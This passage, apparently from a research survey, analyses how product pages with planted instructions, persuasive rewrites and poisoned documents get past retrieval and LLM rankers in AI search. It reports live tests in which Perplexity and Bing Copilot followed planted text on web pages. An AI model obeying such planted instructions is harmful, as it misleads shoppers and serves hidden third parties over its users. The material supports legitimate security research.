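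BM25's length penalty explains the loss at retrieval. Suppose a product text of average length contains a query word once, and the attacker appends an instruction half as long as the text that doesn't contain the word. With the usual constants, the word's contribution falls from 1.0 to 0.83 times its IDF. If the added passage mentions the word twice, the contribution rises to 1.42 times its IDF. Dense retrieval also penalised the override, but less, and 68% of the edited products survived retrieval.

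CORE benefits for the same reason. The example that guides its argument style leads the model to repeat the shopper's query several times, so text meant to persuade the generator also matches the search. With dense retrieval, 98.5% of these products survived. On the 55 queries both retrievers shared, dense retrieval placed these products about 2.2 ranks higher than BM25 did and got them to the generator about 20 percentage points more often. CORE was the only attack for which the choice of retriever made a consistent difference. The benefit depends on knowing the query, which the experimenters gave to the attacker.

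The argument style was also the only strong attack that did better end to end than in the frozen context, by about four points. This gain may be chance, because with 200 queries the sampling error of a rate near 50% is about seven points either way. Still, retrieval did not noticeably hurt this attack.

TAP's products survived retrieval almost as often as CORE's, but the ranker eliminated more than half of those that remained. TAP's drafts are aimed at the generator, the model that writes the answer. In a separate test that gave the ten candidates straight to the generator, it recommended 78% of TAP's products from the tenth slot, close to the roughly 80% in the published claims. The rate fell to 57% with the ranker added and to 40% with retrieval added as well. In another comparison from the same study, with targets chosen by their rank in the retriever's list, adding the ranker lowered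 the rate by only about six points, so the size of the ranker's effect on TAP is uncertain.

The instruction override shows the opposite pattern. The generator alone recommended 11% of the products promoted by this attack when they were in the tenth slot, compared with 44% in the frozen test with a ranker. The ranker follows the planted text and moves the product to the front, where the generator is more likely to recommend it. Averaged over all seven attacks, adding a ranker to a frozen list raised success by 16.5 points.

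The gradient-based attacks reached at most 2.5% both end to end and in the frozen context, so the pipeline did not cause their failure. Yin's group attributes it to the attacks being tuned for a generator's answer rather than for a ranker. The texts probably also don't carry over to a new prompt. In *GEO-BENCH*, Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the same three attacks on lists without any retrieval stage. They tuned the texts on the ranker's own weights but used a ranking prompt that the attacks had not seen. On a list of ten, the average gain was between 0.1 and 0.3 places. Six styles of ordinary rewriting, by a model that never queried the ranker, gained 0.7 to 1.1 places, and TAP gained the most. Xiyang Hu is again a co-author, so rivalry between groups can't easily explain the low scores. Nimase and colleagues also found that the evaluation script alone could change a method's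 measured gain five-fold, which is a reason to distrust small differences between studies.

### Products that started in sixth place

For products that started sixth, the overall gap between the two protocols disappears, with the seven attacks averaging a 33% success rate in both. The instruction override's success rate still fell, from 45% in the frozen context to 29% end to end. TAP stayed at 56%. CORE's imitation reviews rose from 58% to 66%, and its arguments rose from 56% to 70%.

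These products started further above the retrieval cut-off, and an average of 89% survived retrieval, compared with 80% of the rank-10 products. A product in sixth place also needs to gain only one place to reach the generator. So the claim that frozen-context tests overstate attacks holds for text that ignores the query and for pages near the retrieval cut-off. But for query-matched text on a page just below the generator's cut-off, the frozen test understated success by 8 to 14 points.

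### Late in the ranker's list, early in the generator's

Yin and colleagues also tested whether an attacked product's position in the prompt matters. They swapped each attacked product with the unattacked product in slot 6 or slot 10 and left the other eight in place. They then gave the same ten products to the ranker and, separately, straight to the generator. The table shows the results for products that started in tenth place, averaged over both retrievers.

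| Attack | Ranker puts it in its top three: slot 6 | Ranker: slot 10 | Generator recommends it: slot 6 | Generator: slot 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction override | 31% | 66% | 13% | 11% |
| CORE, arguments | 43% | 59% | 39% | 31% |
| CORE, reviews | 44% | 62% | 40% | 30% |
| TAP | 40% | 58% | 87% | 78% |

The ranker promoted attacked products more often when they came last, and the generator chose them more often when they came earlier. The generator's preference fits what Chen and Koudas found when they shuffled ChatGPT's sources. Yin's group moved only attacked products, so the figures don't separate the models' ordinary position preferences from any extra effect of position on the attack.

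Together the two preferences favour a page that the retriever ranks just high enough to include. The page enters the ranker's prompt near the end, where planted text works best, and if the ranker promotes it, it enters the generator's prompt near the start. An attacker can't choose the page's position in the ranker's prompt, since it depends on how the retriever scores every other page.

The preferences probably also explain the override's losses at the ranker. The frozen-context protocol keeps the edited product in the tenth slot, where the ranker is most easily swayed. In the end-to-end test, the product's slot depends on its new retrieval score, and some surviving products presumably moved to less favourable slots. The study does not report their slots, so this remains a guess.

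### Choices that favour the attacker, and choices that don't

The selection of targets matters most for a seller. Every target was already in the ranker's list before the attack, in sixth or tenth place, so the test measures what an edit does for a page that the search already finds. For a page that appears in a share r of the relevant searches, the overall success rate is

P(success) = r × s + (1 − r) × u

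where s is the success rate from inside the list and u is the rate for searches that did not return the page before the edit. The pipeline study measures s. If a seller's page appears in 20% of relevant searches and s is 54%, the first part gives 11%, and the rest depends on u, which nobody in this study measured. For an instruction override, u should be close to zero, because the added text makes the page harder to find. For text that repeats the query it could be much larger, since such text can pull in a page that the search previously missed. Selecting already-retrieved targets therefore overstates the success of a typical seller, by a lot for overrides and by an unknown amount for query-matched text.

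The experimenters tuned attacks on Qwen3-8B, the same model that ranked the products and wrote the recommendations. They chose it partly because earlier tests had found it very vulnerable. An outside attacker would have to guess which system to tune on, so this choice overstates the success of all the tuned attacks. It also makes the failure of the gradient-based attacks more convincing, because they failed even when tuned on the model they targeted.

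For the instruction override, the small model may bias the result the other way. In the listwise tests by Qian's group, criteria hijacking succeeded far less often against Qwen3-8B than against much larger models. A larger ranker might promote more of the override products it received, but the final rate could not exceed the share that survives retrieval, which was 50.5% with BM25 and 68% with dense retrieval. Qwen3-8B also wrote CORE's texts, and a stronger model might write more persuasive ones.

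The ranker saw only titles and bullet points. A real shop also has data on ratings, reviews, brand reputation and sales history, which a seller can't easily forge. Yin's group says its figures may be too high for this reason.

The top-ten cut-off probably makes retrieval look like a stricter filter than it would be with a longer candidate list. After the override, the edited products' average rank with BM25 was 10.9. About half of them stayed in the top ten, so the rest must have ranked between 12th and 16th on average, assuming that the average counts them at their retrieval rank. A ranker that takes the top 100, like the one in the TREC tests, would have received most of them. The page counts that Jiang's group measured for ChatGPT don't settle which depth is realistic, since they work out to about 15 pages per query in one setting and six in another. On the open web, the same loss of score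 could also push a page down further than it did here, because many more pages compete for each place.

The sample of products is also unrepresentative. To compare the four labels, the group chose rank-10 targets so that each label made up a quarter of the sample, whereas 44% of the labelled products in the full dataset are exact matches and 5% are complements. CORE worked about equally well for every label, but TAP was markedly weaker on irrelevant products, so its average probably slightly understates how well it would work for a seller whose product fits the query.

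The pipeline sends the shopper's exact words to the retriever, whereas commercial engines rewrite them first. Yin and colleagues list query rewriting among the features that could weaken or strengthen an attack. On balance, the end-to-end rates of 40–54% apply to a well-informed attacker whose product is already on the edge of the list, and they are too high for a seller who must guess the query and the model.

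### Pages optimised without knowing the query

The largest other end-to-end test, *SAGEO Arena* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), covers ordinary GEO without planted instructions. It uses 171,003 web pages, collected by running 2,700 queries from nine research datasets through Google. BM25 finds 100 candidate passages, the ranking model Qwen3-Reranker-4B scores each against the query, and GPT-5-mini writes an answer from the top ten. For each query, the researchers picked one page at random from those that had reached GPT-5-mini. A language model that was not given the query then rewrote the page in one of ten styles, for example by adding statistics or simplifying the language. The researchers rebuilt the index and ran the search again.

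The table gives the share of target pages at each stage, averaged over the ten styles except in the last row. AutoGEO rewrites pages using rules learned from what AI search engines tend to cite.

| Edited part of the page | In the retriever's top 20 | In the ranker's top ten | Cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 100% | 50% |
| Body text | 53% | 84% | 47% |
| Title, description, headings and markup | 71% | 83% | 52% |
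| Both | 67% | 75% | 48% |
| Body text, AutoGEO only | 37% | 58% | 39% |

Rewriting the body text lowered the overall citation rate, even though it seems to have made the generator more likely to cite the pages it received. About 56% of the edited pages that still reached the generator earned a citation (47 of 84), compared with 50% before editing. For AutoGEO the figure was 67%. A frozen-context test would have recorded a large gain for AutoGEO, but 42% of the pages no longer reached the generator, so the overall citation rate fell. Part of the apparent gain may come from selection, because the pages that still reached the generator after editing were perhaps better matches to begin with.

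The survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) uses these results to explain that both kinds of test can be right because an edit can help a page that the generator already has and still lower the page's overall chance of being cited.

Kim and colleagues agree with Yin's group on why the losses occur. Apart from AutoGEO, adding technical terms lost the most retrieval places, because they replace the common words that people search for. AutoGEO's long additions diluted the words that BM25 matches. Titles and descriptions packed with names and numbers improved retrieval for the same reason that CORE's repeated queries did. AutoGEO reduced the share of pages in the top 20 by 36% with BM25 but only by 2% with dense retrieval.

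The ranker raised attack success in Yin's pipeline but was the main obstacle in Kim's. Much of this difference comes from the choice of targets. Kim's group started with pages already in the ranker's top ten, so an edit could only push them out, whereas Yin's group started with products outside the top five, which could only move in. The rankers also differ, since Kim's (Qwen3-Reranker-4B) scores each passage separately and Yin's read all ten products in one prompt. A seller should expect a result between the two, depending on whether the ranker already selects its page.

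### Attacks built for every stage

Research on corpus poisoning, where an attacker adds whole documents to a collection to make a model give false answers, has found a similar gap. In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) ran three published attacks on question-answering data with six language models. The attacks succeeded in 84–96% of cases in a simple pipeline without a ranker, but in 12–37% after the group split documents into short passages and added a ranker. Splitting broke up much of the misleading text so that it no longer matched the query, and the ranker preferred passages that answered the question by themselves.

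Nie and colleagues then tuned an attack for retrieval, splitting and ranking together, and it succeeded in 89–96% of cases in the same full pipeline. Their attacker has much more freedom than a seller, since it writes entire documents for known questions and can tune them on open models similar to the target's. Nie's team also ran the older attacks themselves and had an interest in showing that their own was better. Even so, the result limits how much defenders can rely on Yin's findings. A pipeline defeats attacks designed for one stage, but someone who knows its general structure can design for all of them. In some tests, the complete pipeline even looks more dangerous than a setup that assumes the page is always retrieved. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) reports 26% success at making GPT-4o-mini run code with text built to be retrieved, against 4% for a planted instruction simply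 placed in the prompt.

### Reaching the prompt and changing the answer

A page that reaches the generator can still have no effect on the answer. In *SearchInject* (2026), all 104 selected pages with planted instructions entered the top five when no defence was active, but the evaluation confirmed no case in which a model carried out the instruction. It left 48 of 1,248 judgements unresolved. The two models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, are small and answered only 38–52% of the clean questions correctly, so they may have failed to follow the planted instructions partly because they lack general skill. The result is therefore weak evidence about larger models.

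In *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, Li, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on half of the pipeline. They rewrote one of ten fixed candidate pages with seven GEO methods, kept the facts unchanged, let a ranking model choose five pages and asked five language models for an answer. GPT-5.5 used the rewritten page as a source in 45% of answers and Claude Opus 4.8 in 53%, with an average of 50% across the five models. Getting a page used as a source is much easier than making a model obey an instruction, and the rate includes pages that the model would have used without any rewriting. A ranker that keeps five pages out of ten lets an average page through half the time, so a 50% rate doesn't show by itself how much the rewriting achieved. The page also started in the candidate set, so the test can't show whether the rewritten version would still have been found.

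## Attackers who do not know the query or the competing pages

The attackers in Yin's pipeline study knew the shopper's exact words, and several of their methods also used the rival products' text. An earbud seller can only estimate both, and an edit tuned to a wrong estimate may do little for the searches that shoppers actually trigger.

### What a seller could find out

The table orders what an attacker might know, from the most to the least.

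| The attacker knows | How a seller could approximate it | Why the approximation goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The exact query, the candidate pages and their order | Ask the engine through an API that returns its searches and sources | The list changes from run to run, and the API differs from the website |
| The exact query and the candidate pages | Copy the top Google or Bing results | The AI engine retrieves mostly different pages |
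| The exact query only | Read the sample of search phrases in Microsoft's dashboard | The engine rewrites each question afresh |
| The query's main words | Collect terms from customers' questions | Rewriting drops words and adds years or brands |
| The topic only | Rely on knowledge of the market | One topic covers many queries, each with its own rivals |

Copying public search results is free, but building a retriever gives the seller more control. The seller could download a few hundred pages on running earbuds, index them with BM25 and an open encoder, add its own page and test an edit within seconds. This test can show that a planted passage lowers the page's score, because BM25 penalizes length in any index, but not where the page would rank in an index of millions.

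A seller who repeats a question to the engine will usually find the most frequent competitors first. A rival page that appears in 30% of searches has a 17% chance of being missed in five runs and a 3% chance in ten. One that appears in 5% of searches has a 36% chance of being missed in 20 runs, and many of the pages ChatGPT retrieves are about that rare. The seller's test account may also get different results from a shopper's account if the engine uses location or earlier questions.

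Whatever the seller learns goes out of date. *Topic-oriented Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Neural Ranking Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) simulates new documents arriving, old ones disappearing, and the search system detecting a suddenly promoted document and training its ranker to push it down. After each change, the attacker needs fresh rankings from the target system to update its stand-in model.

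### Tuning for one list or for many

Let S(t′, q, C) be the chance that the edited page t′ reaches the position the seller wants for query q and candidate set C. It is zero if the page is not in C. A seller who trusts a single guess, q\* and C\*, looks for the edit that maximises

S(t′, q\*, C\*)

A seller who admits to being unsure maximises the average instead:

sum over q of P(q) × [sum over C of P(C | q, t′) × S(t′, q, C)]

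P(q) is the share of relevant searches that use query q, and P(C | q, t′) is the chance that retrieval produces candidate set C after the edit. The average objective therefore includes an edit's effect on retrieval, which the fixed objective leaves out. Nobody can compute the full sum, but the seller can estimate it from a sample. With ten likely queries and five plausible lists for each, the seller needs 50 ranker calls per draft, compared with one for a single fixed list.

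Tuning to one guess pays off only if the guess is right often enough. Suppose the guess fits a share w of the relevant searches. The tuned edit succeeds at rate a in those searches and at rate b in the rest, while an edit tuned for the average succeeds at rate g overall. The tuned edit is better when

w × a + (1 − w) × b > g, which means w > (g − b) / (a − b)

Suppose an edit tuned to a guessed query succeeds 54% of the time when the guess fits (a), which is the end-to-end rate of CORE's argument style in Yin's pipeline. Assume for illustration that the tuned edit succeeds 10% of the time when the guess doesn't fit (b), and that a general edit succeeds 30% of the time (g). The guess then has to fit about 45% of searches for the tuned edit to match the general one. If it fits only 20%, the tuned edit succeeds 19% of the time, 11 points less than the general one.

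The benchmark by Nimase and colleagues measures how well attacks work when the attacker has guessed wrong about the ranker. It groups 15 methods by the attacker's access: the model's weights but not the platform's ranking prompt, the ability to submit lists and read the ranks, or no access. The group tested the methods on 729 target items and took each item's median rank over ten shuffled orders. More access did not bring larger gains, since gradient attacks, which use the model's weights, did worse than ordinary rewriting.

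Feedback from the ranker helped. TAP scored its drafts against Llama-3.1-8B and moved 24% of targets into first place. When the same attacker model was asked once for a persuasive addition and got no feedback, it moved 7%. TAP's search took about 74 ranker calls per target and used the same list of competing pages as the final test, so its lead is a best case.

The table shows how many places the same texts gained when the group applied them to other rankers, converted to a list of ten. "Content improvement" is a single GPT-4o-mini rewrite that combines several styles, such as adding statistics and quotations.

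| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Mistral-7B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP, tuned on Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| Content improvement, no ranker | 1.1 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| One request, no feedback | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

On Mistral-7B, the seller would have done better with the plain rewrite than with text tuned on the wrong model. On GPT-4o-mini, the two were statistically tied. TAP kept most of its gain on Qwen2.5-14B, so a wrong guess about the ranker doesn't always ruin an attack. The benchmark used fixed lists, so it doesn't show how much a wrong guess about the rivals would weaken an attack.

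### Learning from the ranked list

In *Attack-in-the-Chain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied an attacker who knows the exact query and can see the ranked list but not the model that produced it. For each query, BM25 picks 100 web documents and a neural ranker reorders them. A language model then edits the target document in five rounds.

1. A program samples up to 20 documents that rank above the target, favouring the highest, and the language model picks five of them as examples.
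2. For each example, the language model works key phrases from it into the target. It changes 25 × (target's rank − example's rank) / (target's original rank) words, so a page still in its original 50th place changes 20 words when the example ranks tenth.
3. The ranker places all five drafts, and the best one starts the next round.

Each attack takes 25 submissions, with five drafts in each of five rounds. PRADA, an older attack that first trains a stand-in model, needed 218. The group tested the method on 1,000 queries from MS MARCO, a large public collection of web documents, with GPT-3.5 as the editor. One of the target rankers was RankLLM, a small model trained to imitate ChatGPT's rankings. Of the documents that started between 30th and 60th place, 87.5% reached RankLLM's top ten, compared with 31.6% of those from the bottom of the list.

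Much of this gain was possible without seeing the list. Replacing some of the document's words with the query's words, which requires only the query, moved 79.4% of the mid-ranked documents and 19.7% of the bottom-ranked ones into the top ten. Adding the competing documents' text and the 25 rounds of feedback raised those shares by about eight and twelve percentage points, respectively.

A seller could hardly get the same feedback on the open web, because the search engine's crawler has to fetch each draft before the engine can rank it. If the crawler visited the page once a week, testing 25 drafts would take almost six months, and the competing pages would change in the meantime.

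### Writing a new page for the query

In *Illusions of Relevance*, Tamber and Lin (2025) studied an attacker who adds one passage to the collection to put unrelated text in front of searchers. They used the 2019 and 2020 TREC queries. The passage competed with the entire collection for dense retrievers and with BM25's top 100 passages for rerankers.

In one set of tests, a random passage began with the query repeated three times. In another, only the query's content words were repeated, without words such as "the" and "of". The table shows how often the passage reached the top five, averaged over the models of each type.

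| Words repeated at the start | Five dense retrievers | Four rerankers |
|---|---|---|
| Full query | 41% | 53% |
| Content words only | 21% | 37% |

Dropping the function words halved the average success rate on the retrievers. The rates varied widely, and content words alone succeeded 13% of the time on one retriever and 32% on another.

A better method was to have GPT-4o write a relevant passage of about 100 words for the query and put an unrelated sentence at its start. The passage reached the top five in 61% of trials on the retrievers and 75% on the rerankers, and ranked first in 30% and 39%, respectively. Tamber and Lin also tested an attacker who knows which existing passage ranks highest, copies it and adds the unrelated sentence. The copy did worse, reaching the top five in 49% and 59% of trials and rarely ranking first, probably because the original stayed in the collection and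 competed with it.

Tamber and Lin argue that an attacker does not need the exact query, but their tests only partly support this, because the content words came from the exact query and GPT-4o wrote each passage for that query. The tests do not measure the harder case in which a seller expects the query "sweatproof earbuds" but the user searches for "secure-fit running headphones."

*Few-Shot Adversarial Attacks against Neural Ranking Models*, an anonymous 2025 conference submission, studies an attacker who writes whole documents for a known query. It uses health questions from two TREC collections, with 22 and 27 usable topics. For each topic, the experimenters assembled up to ten helpful and ten harmful documents, as labelled by human assessors. GPT-4o then wrote a new misleading document, given a health question and three examples of harmful documents about other topics. The attacker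 saw neither the rival documents nor the ranker's scores.

On average, the new documents outranked about 90% of the helpful ones in tests on two older rerankers, monoBERT and monoT5, and two OpenAI embedding models. GPT-4o did about as well when it received only the question and the false position to argue for, so the high ranks did not depend on the examples. Rewritten or paraphrased versions of existing harmful documents did much worse, often outranking fewer than half of the helpful documents.

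These rates overstate how well the attack promoted misinformation. According to GPT-4o's own check, only 68% of its documents on the 2020 topics and 85% on the 2021 topics argued for the intended false claim, but the ranking score counted all of them. When DeepSeek-R1 wrote the documents instead, only 31% of those on the 2020 topics kept the false claim, yet its 2020 documents outranked the helpful ones at least as often as GPT-4o's did. The documents also competed only against a small labelled pool and did not have to be retrieved by a search stage first.

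Both studies suggest that the earbud seller's practical option is to publish an article that answers a likely query well and mentions its product. The seller would not need to know anything about rival pages, and a helpful article would count as ordinary SEO. The article would still have to match a query that the engine actually issues.

### Knowing only the topic

Liu's 2023 study gives a formal goal for an attacker with many queries in mind. Its example is a shoe seller who wants to rank for "shoes for running" and "hiking shoe" with the same page. For a group of queries Q, an edit succeeds at level α if

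(number of queries in Q for which t′ ranks higher than t) / |Q| ≥ α

and if t′ stays sufficiently similar in meaning to t. With 20 queries and α = 0.5, the page has to rise for at least ten of them. The study built 200 such groups from MS MARCO, with 20 queries each, and picked target documents with an average rank between 95 and 100. It reports that its method clearly outperformed older attacks. But the measure counts a rise from 98th to 97th place as much as a rise to first, and it ignores how often people ask each query. The attacker also sees the page's rank for the queries it submits, so it knows far more than a topic.

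Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Someone Hid It!*, removed nearly all of this knowledge. Their attacker can read and slightly edit one document but knows neither the query, the rest of the collection nor the retriever. Its goal is to hide the document, as a malicious editor of a wiki page might want to. The attack looks for ten extra tokens that minimise

the largest similarity(g(t′), g(X)) over all texts X on the page's topic

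where g is a stand-in model that turns text into vectors. A language model writes sample queries for the page. The algorithm then alternates between changing the planted tokens to move the page away from the queries and changing the queries to move them closer to the page. Ten sample queries worked better than five, and 15 gave mixed results.

Li's group tested the edited documents on seven retrievers and four subjects. On Qwen1.5-7B, Recall@25, the share of relevant documents among the first 25 results, fell from 0.358 to 0.285. The stand-in was a smaller model from the same family, which probably helped the attack. The score fell from 0.342 to 0.313 on a Mistral-based retriever and hardly changed on Qwen3-Embedding. Two older attacks that received the true query lowered the Qwen1.5 score only to 0.342 and 0.329, though Li's group ran those attacks itself.

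The worst-case goal suits a saboteur, who fails if even one query still finds the page. A seller gains from every query that finds its page, so the average is the better goal. When Li's group reversed the method to promote an off-topic economics document, the share of queries that returned it in the top 50 rose from 0.2% to 0.6%. The group doubts that the method would raise a page's rank for queries the page already fits, since the method works by moving pages into or out of a topic. Kim's group, whose rewriter also lacked the query, found at most a small gain in citations. So far, there is little evidence that an attacker who knows only the topic can reliably promote a product page.

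### One inserted word and the middle of the list

The claim that a single word can promote a page comes from Karmakar, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *One Word is Enough*. Their attack uses the word whose vector lies closest to the average of the query words' vectors. It has three versions:

- Insert the word at the start of the passage.
- Swap it for the most similar word already in the passage.
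- Use the ranker's gradients to find 20 promising positions, try the word in each and keep the best.

The first two versions need only the query. The third also needs the ranker's weights and the rival passages.

The researchers ranked BM25's top 100 passages for each TREC query with two older neural models, BERT and monoT5, and counted any rise in rank as a success. On the 2019 queries with BERT, the gradient version succeeded for 91% of passages and raised them by 13 places on average. Inserting the word at the start succeeded for 57%, with an average rise of 8 places. On monoT5, the two versions succeeded for 65% and 57%, respectively.

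Among passages ranked below the top ten, those between about 40th and 80th place rose most often. The researchers suggest that passages near the top already have very high relevance scores, while those at the bottom are too far from the query's meaning for one word to help.

A rise from 60th to 47th place has no value if the next stage reads only the top ten, but it matters in pipelines with an intermediate cut. For instance, a neural ranker that uses less compute might pass 50 of 100 pages to a larger language model. Karmakar's group mentions such pruning as the reason to worry about mid-ranked passages.

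The same logic makes a modest rise attractive to a seller who does not know its rivals. To come first, a page must beat every rival that appears, but it can get into the generator's prompt by beating enough of them. Suppose the earbuds page outscores half of all the pages that might appear beside it, and nine of these appear at random. It then comes first 0.2% of the time and reaches the top five 50% of the time. If an edit lets it outscore 70% of possible rivals, those chances rise to 4% and 90%. First place remains unlikely, but the page is almost twice as likely to enter the generator's prompt.

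First place is still more valuable than a lower position, because generators cite pages near the top more often, but only strong pages can realistically aim for it. In this example, a page that outscores 90% of possible rivals comes first 39% of the time. A weaker page gains most from edits that get it over the nearest cut-off across many queries.

### Older rankers and language models

Much of the evidence on attackers with limited knowledge comes from models other than today's LLM rankers, as the table shows.

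| Study | What the attacker knows | Models attacked | LLM rankers tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karmakar and colleagues | The query; weights and rivals for the strongest version | BERT, monoT5 | No |
| Liu and colleagues, *Attack-in-the-Chain* | The query and the ranked list | BERT, PROP (a similar model built for ranking), RankLLM | No |
| *Few-Shot Adversarial Attacks against Neural Ranking Models* | The query | monoBERT, monoT5, two embedding models | No |
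| Tamber and Lin | The query or its content words | Five retrievers, four rerankers, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B as relevance judges | Only as judges of single passages |
| Li and colleagues, *Someone Hid It!* | The page only | Seven retrievers, some built on language models | No |
| Nimase and colleagues | From nothing to the model's weights | Four language models, one older-style reranker | Yes |

Karmakar's group leaves LLM rankers to future work. RankLLM was trained on ChatGPT's rankings, but it is a small scoring model that does not follow instructions, so results on it provide little evidence about prompt injection.

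Tests that include both kinds of model suggest that the older results will not carry over unchanged. When Tamber and Lin asked GPT-4o to grade passages from 0 to 3, it never gave a 2 or 3 to a random passage with the query repeated three times, although such passages fooled the rerankers about half the time. GPT-4o had a different weakness, giving the top grade to 53% of relevant passages that opened with an unrelated sentence.

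In Nimase's benchmark, the four language models largely agreed on which methods worked best, with rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.94, but their correlations with the older-style reranker were only 0.17 to 0.59. Adding quotations raised an item by 0.6 to 1.6 places on the language models and lowered it by 0.9 on the reranker. Opening with a summary that restated the product type raised it by 2.6 places on the reranker and 0.7 to 1.3 on the language models. Repeating the query's words therefore seems to matter more for retrievers and older rerankers, while language models respond more to persuasive content. A seller who doesn't know which kind of model an engine runs has a reason to combine repetition and persuasion, as CORE's argument style already does by repeating the query while making a case for the product.

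## Tests on live AI search engines

Most experiments so far have used document collections that the researchers assembled themselves. Commercial engines add a crawler, an index of the whole web and filters that outsiders cannot inspect, so a few groups have put test pages online and asked commercial engines about them. A test page that ranks first in a real search would mislead shoppers, so the groups kept their pages out of ordinary searches or wrote about made-up subjects. These precautions limit how much can be learned from the results about a seller's chances of manipulating a real search.

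### Planted instructions on Perplexity and Bing in 2024

*Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2024) adapts TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) to product rankings. Other researchers had built TAP to get past chatbots' safety training. Pfrommer's group collected manufacturers' pages for eight brands in each of 50 product categories and tried to promote the product that the model usually ranked lowest. A product scores 8 if the answer mentions it first, 7 if it comes second and so on, and 0 if the answer leaves it out.

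1. An attacker model receives the product's name and page text and drafts several versions of a planted text.
2. For each draft, the target model answers the shopper's question twice, with the eight pages in random order. The draft's score is the product's average score.
3. The attacker model reads the answers and scores, notes what to improve and writes three revisions of each of the five best drafts.
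4. The search stops when a draft averages more than 7, or after five rounds.

A full search needs about 140 answers per product. In the laboratory, the texts gained an average of 5.0 places on GPT-4 Turbo, 83% of the possible gain.

The group then reused the GPT-4 Turbo texts on Sonar Large Online, a Perplexity model that can open web pages. They copied all eight manufacturers' pages to their own server, under random file names so that the addresses would not influence the model, and inserted the text 15 times in the target page. The prompt listed the eight addresses and told the model to use only those pages. The targets rose 2.9 places on average, or 54% of the possible gain, which implies a move from about sixth place to between third and fourth.

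A seller could copy the method cheaply, since the fees for all the group's experiments came to about $515. But the tests supplied eight web addresses in the prompt, which shoppers don't do. For Perplexity's public website, which also runs its own searches, the group had only anecdotal evidence from a test with blenders. Without planted text, the site tended not to choose among the three pages in the prompt and drew on other sources. With it, the site consistently recommended the target, and two answers repeated a planted sentence word for word.

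For *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025), Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr tested Bing Copilot and Perplexity in 2024. They put 50 pages about invented cameras, books and news stories on their laboratory's domain. No ordinary search would have returned these pages, so most prompts named the products and told the engine to look for them on that domain. They planted simple instructions in the pages without optimising them. The table compares the main live tests from 2024.

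| Test | How the engine got the page | Competing pages | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfrommer and colleagues, Sonar Large Online | The prompt listed its address | Copies of seven other manufacturers' pages | Average gain of 2.9 places out of eight |
| Nestaas and colleagues, cameras on Bing Copilot | The prompt named the camera and the domain | Three real cameras from known brands, plus other invented ones | Recommended 59.4% of the time with planted text, 34.0% without |
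| Nestaas and colleagues, their laboratory's GitHub page on Bing Copilot and Perplexity | The engine found it | The laboratory's main website and other pages about it | All 28 answers that used the page followed the planted text |

The 34.0% baseline in the camera test may be too low. An appendix derives the figures from a single experiment, and the real cameras have the same rate, 57.9%, before and after the attack. The 34.0% is therefore probably the rate for invented cameras that had no planted text but appeared in the same answers as the attacked one. Planted text can make those other cameras less likely to be recommended. When Bing compared only two invented cameras, it always recommended both if neither had planted text. When one did, Bing was 2.5 times as likely to recommend it as the other.

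The GitHub test is the only one in the table in which an engine had to find the page itself. The planted text told the model that the GitHub page was the only reliable source about the laboratory. In 30 runs with three models, Perplexity read the page 23 times, and all 23 answers repeated the claim. Bing Copilot did much the same in five out of five runs. This shows that planted instructions could survive a commercial engine's retrieval and page processing. But the question was about the laboratory, and both of its pages already ranked among the top five results for its domain name. A seller of earbuds doesn't have that advantage when a shopper asks for "wireless earbuds for running".

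Nestaas and colleagues also found that Copilot used at least one page ranked below tenth on Bing in half of the searches, and that the order in which it read pages had a correlation of 0.84 with Bing's ranking. In 2024, a seller could therefore use Bing's public results to estimate whether Copilot would see its page. A low position may even have helped. In one test, text on one page promoted a different website, and it worked best on the last page that Copilot read. Yin's group later found the same preference for late positions in its ranker. Promoting a website from another site's page succeeded at most 25% of the time on Bing, compared with 95–100% for text on the promoted page itself. If several sellers planted instructions at once, all of them could lose recommendations.

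Pfrommer and colleagues checked whether planted text would make a page harder to find. An encoder's vectors for the original and edited pages had a median similarity of 0.93, compared with 0.47 for two arbitrary pages. But they checked pages with only one copy of the text, while the live pages had 15. Even a small shift in its vector can make a page lose its place when rival pages score almost the same, as the retrieval losses in Yin's pipeline show.

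Both engines have changed since then. Until April 2024, Bing passed Copilot at most 400 characters of each test page, and Nestaas's group kept the pages short so that all the text would fit. The instruction therefore made up much of what the model read, which probably helped the attack. Bing later passed on thousands of characters per page, and Microsoft added protections after the group reported the problem. Nestaas's group says nobody can repeat its experiments exactly.

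### Google's spam pages on nine search products

Chen and colleagues examined whether the spam that reaches Google's results also reaches AI search answers. They surveyed the five commercial products mentioned most often in Google's results on AI search (ChatGPT, Gemini, Google AI Overviews, Perplexity and Komo) and five popular open-source ones (Open WebUI, Khoj, Storm, Perplexica and GPT Researcher). They divided the work of these products into understanding the query, retrieving pages and summarising them. They left AI Overviews out of the experiments because it was not consistently available.

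To find spam, the group sent Google 2,499 terms linked to illegal content and 9,301 trending search terms, and saved the top 50 results for each. Classifiers then picked out five kinds of black-hat SEO, and the final set had 200 pages of each kind:

- cloaking
- keyword stuffing, which fills a page with popular search terms
- link farms, networks of poor sites that link to one another
- redirection, which sends visitors from a reputable site to the promoted one
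- semantic confusion, which hides an illicit advertisement in copied legitimate text

The group submitted each page's original search term to nine products three times, 27,000 requests in all. On average, the products ran no search for 15.7% of the terms. When they did search, the spam page was missing from the retrieved pages 98.2% of the time. When they retrieved it, they left it out of the final references 85.2% of the time. The overall blocking rate is

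1 − (1 − 0.157) × (1 − 0.982) × (1 − 0.852) = 99.78%

Of 1,000 spam pages, about 15 reach the retrieved list and two reach the answer. The group's figures for each stage imply that Komo cited about 1.6% of the pages, Perplexity about 0.6%, and ChatGPT none.

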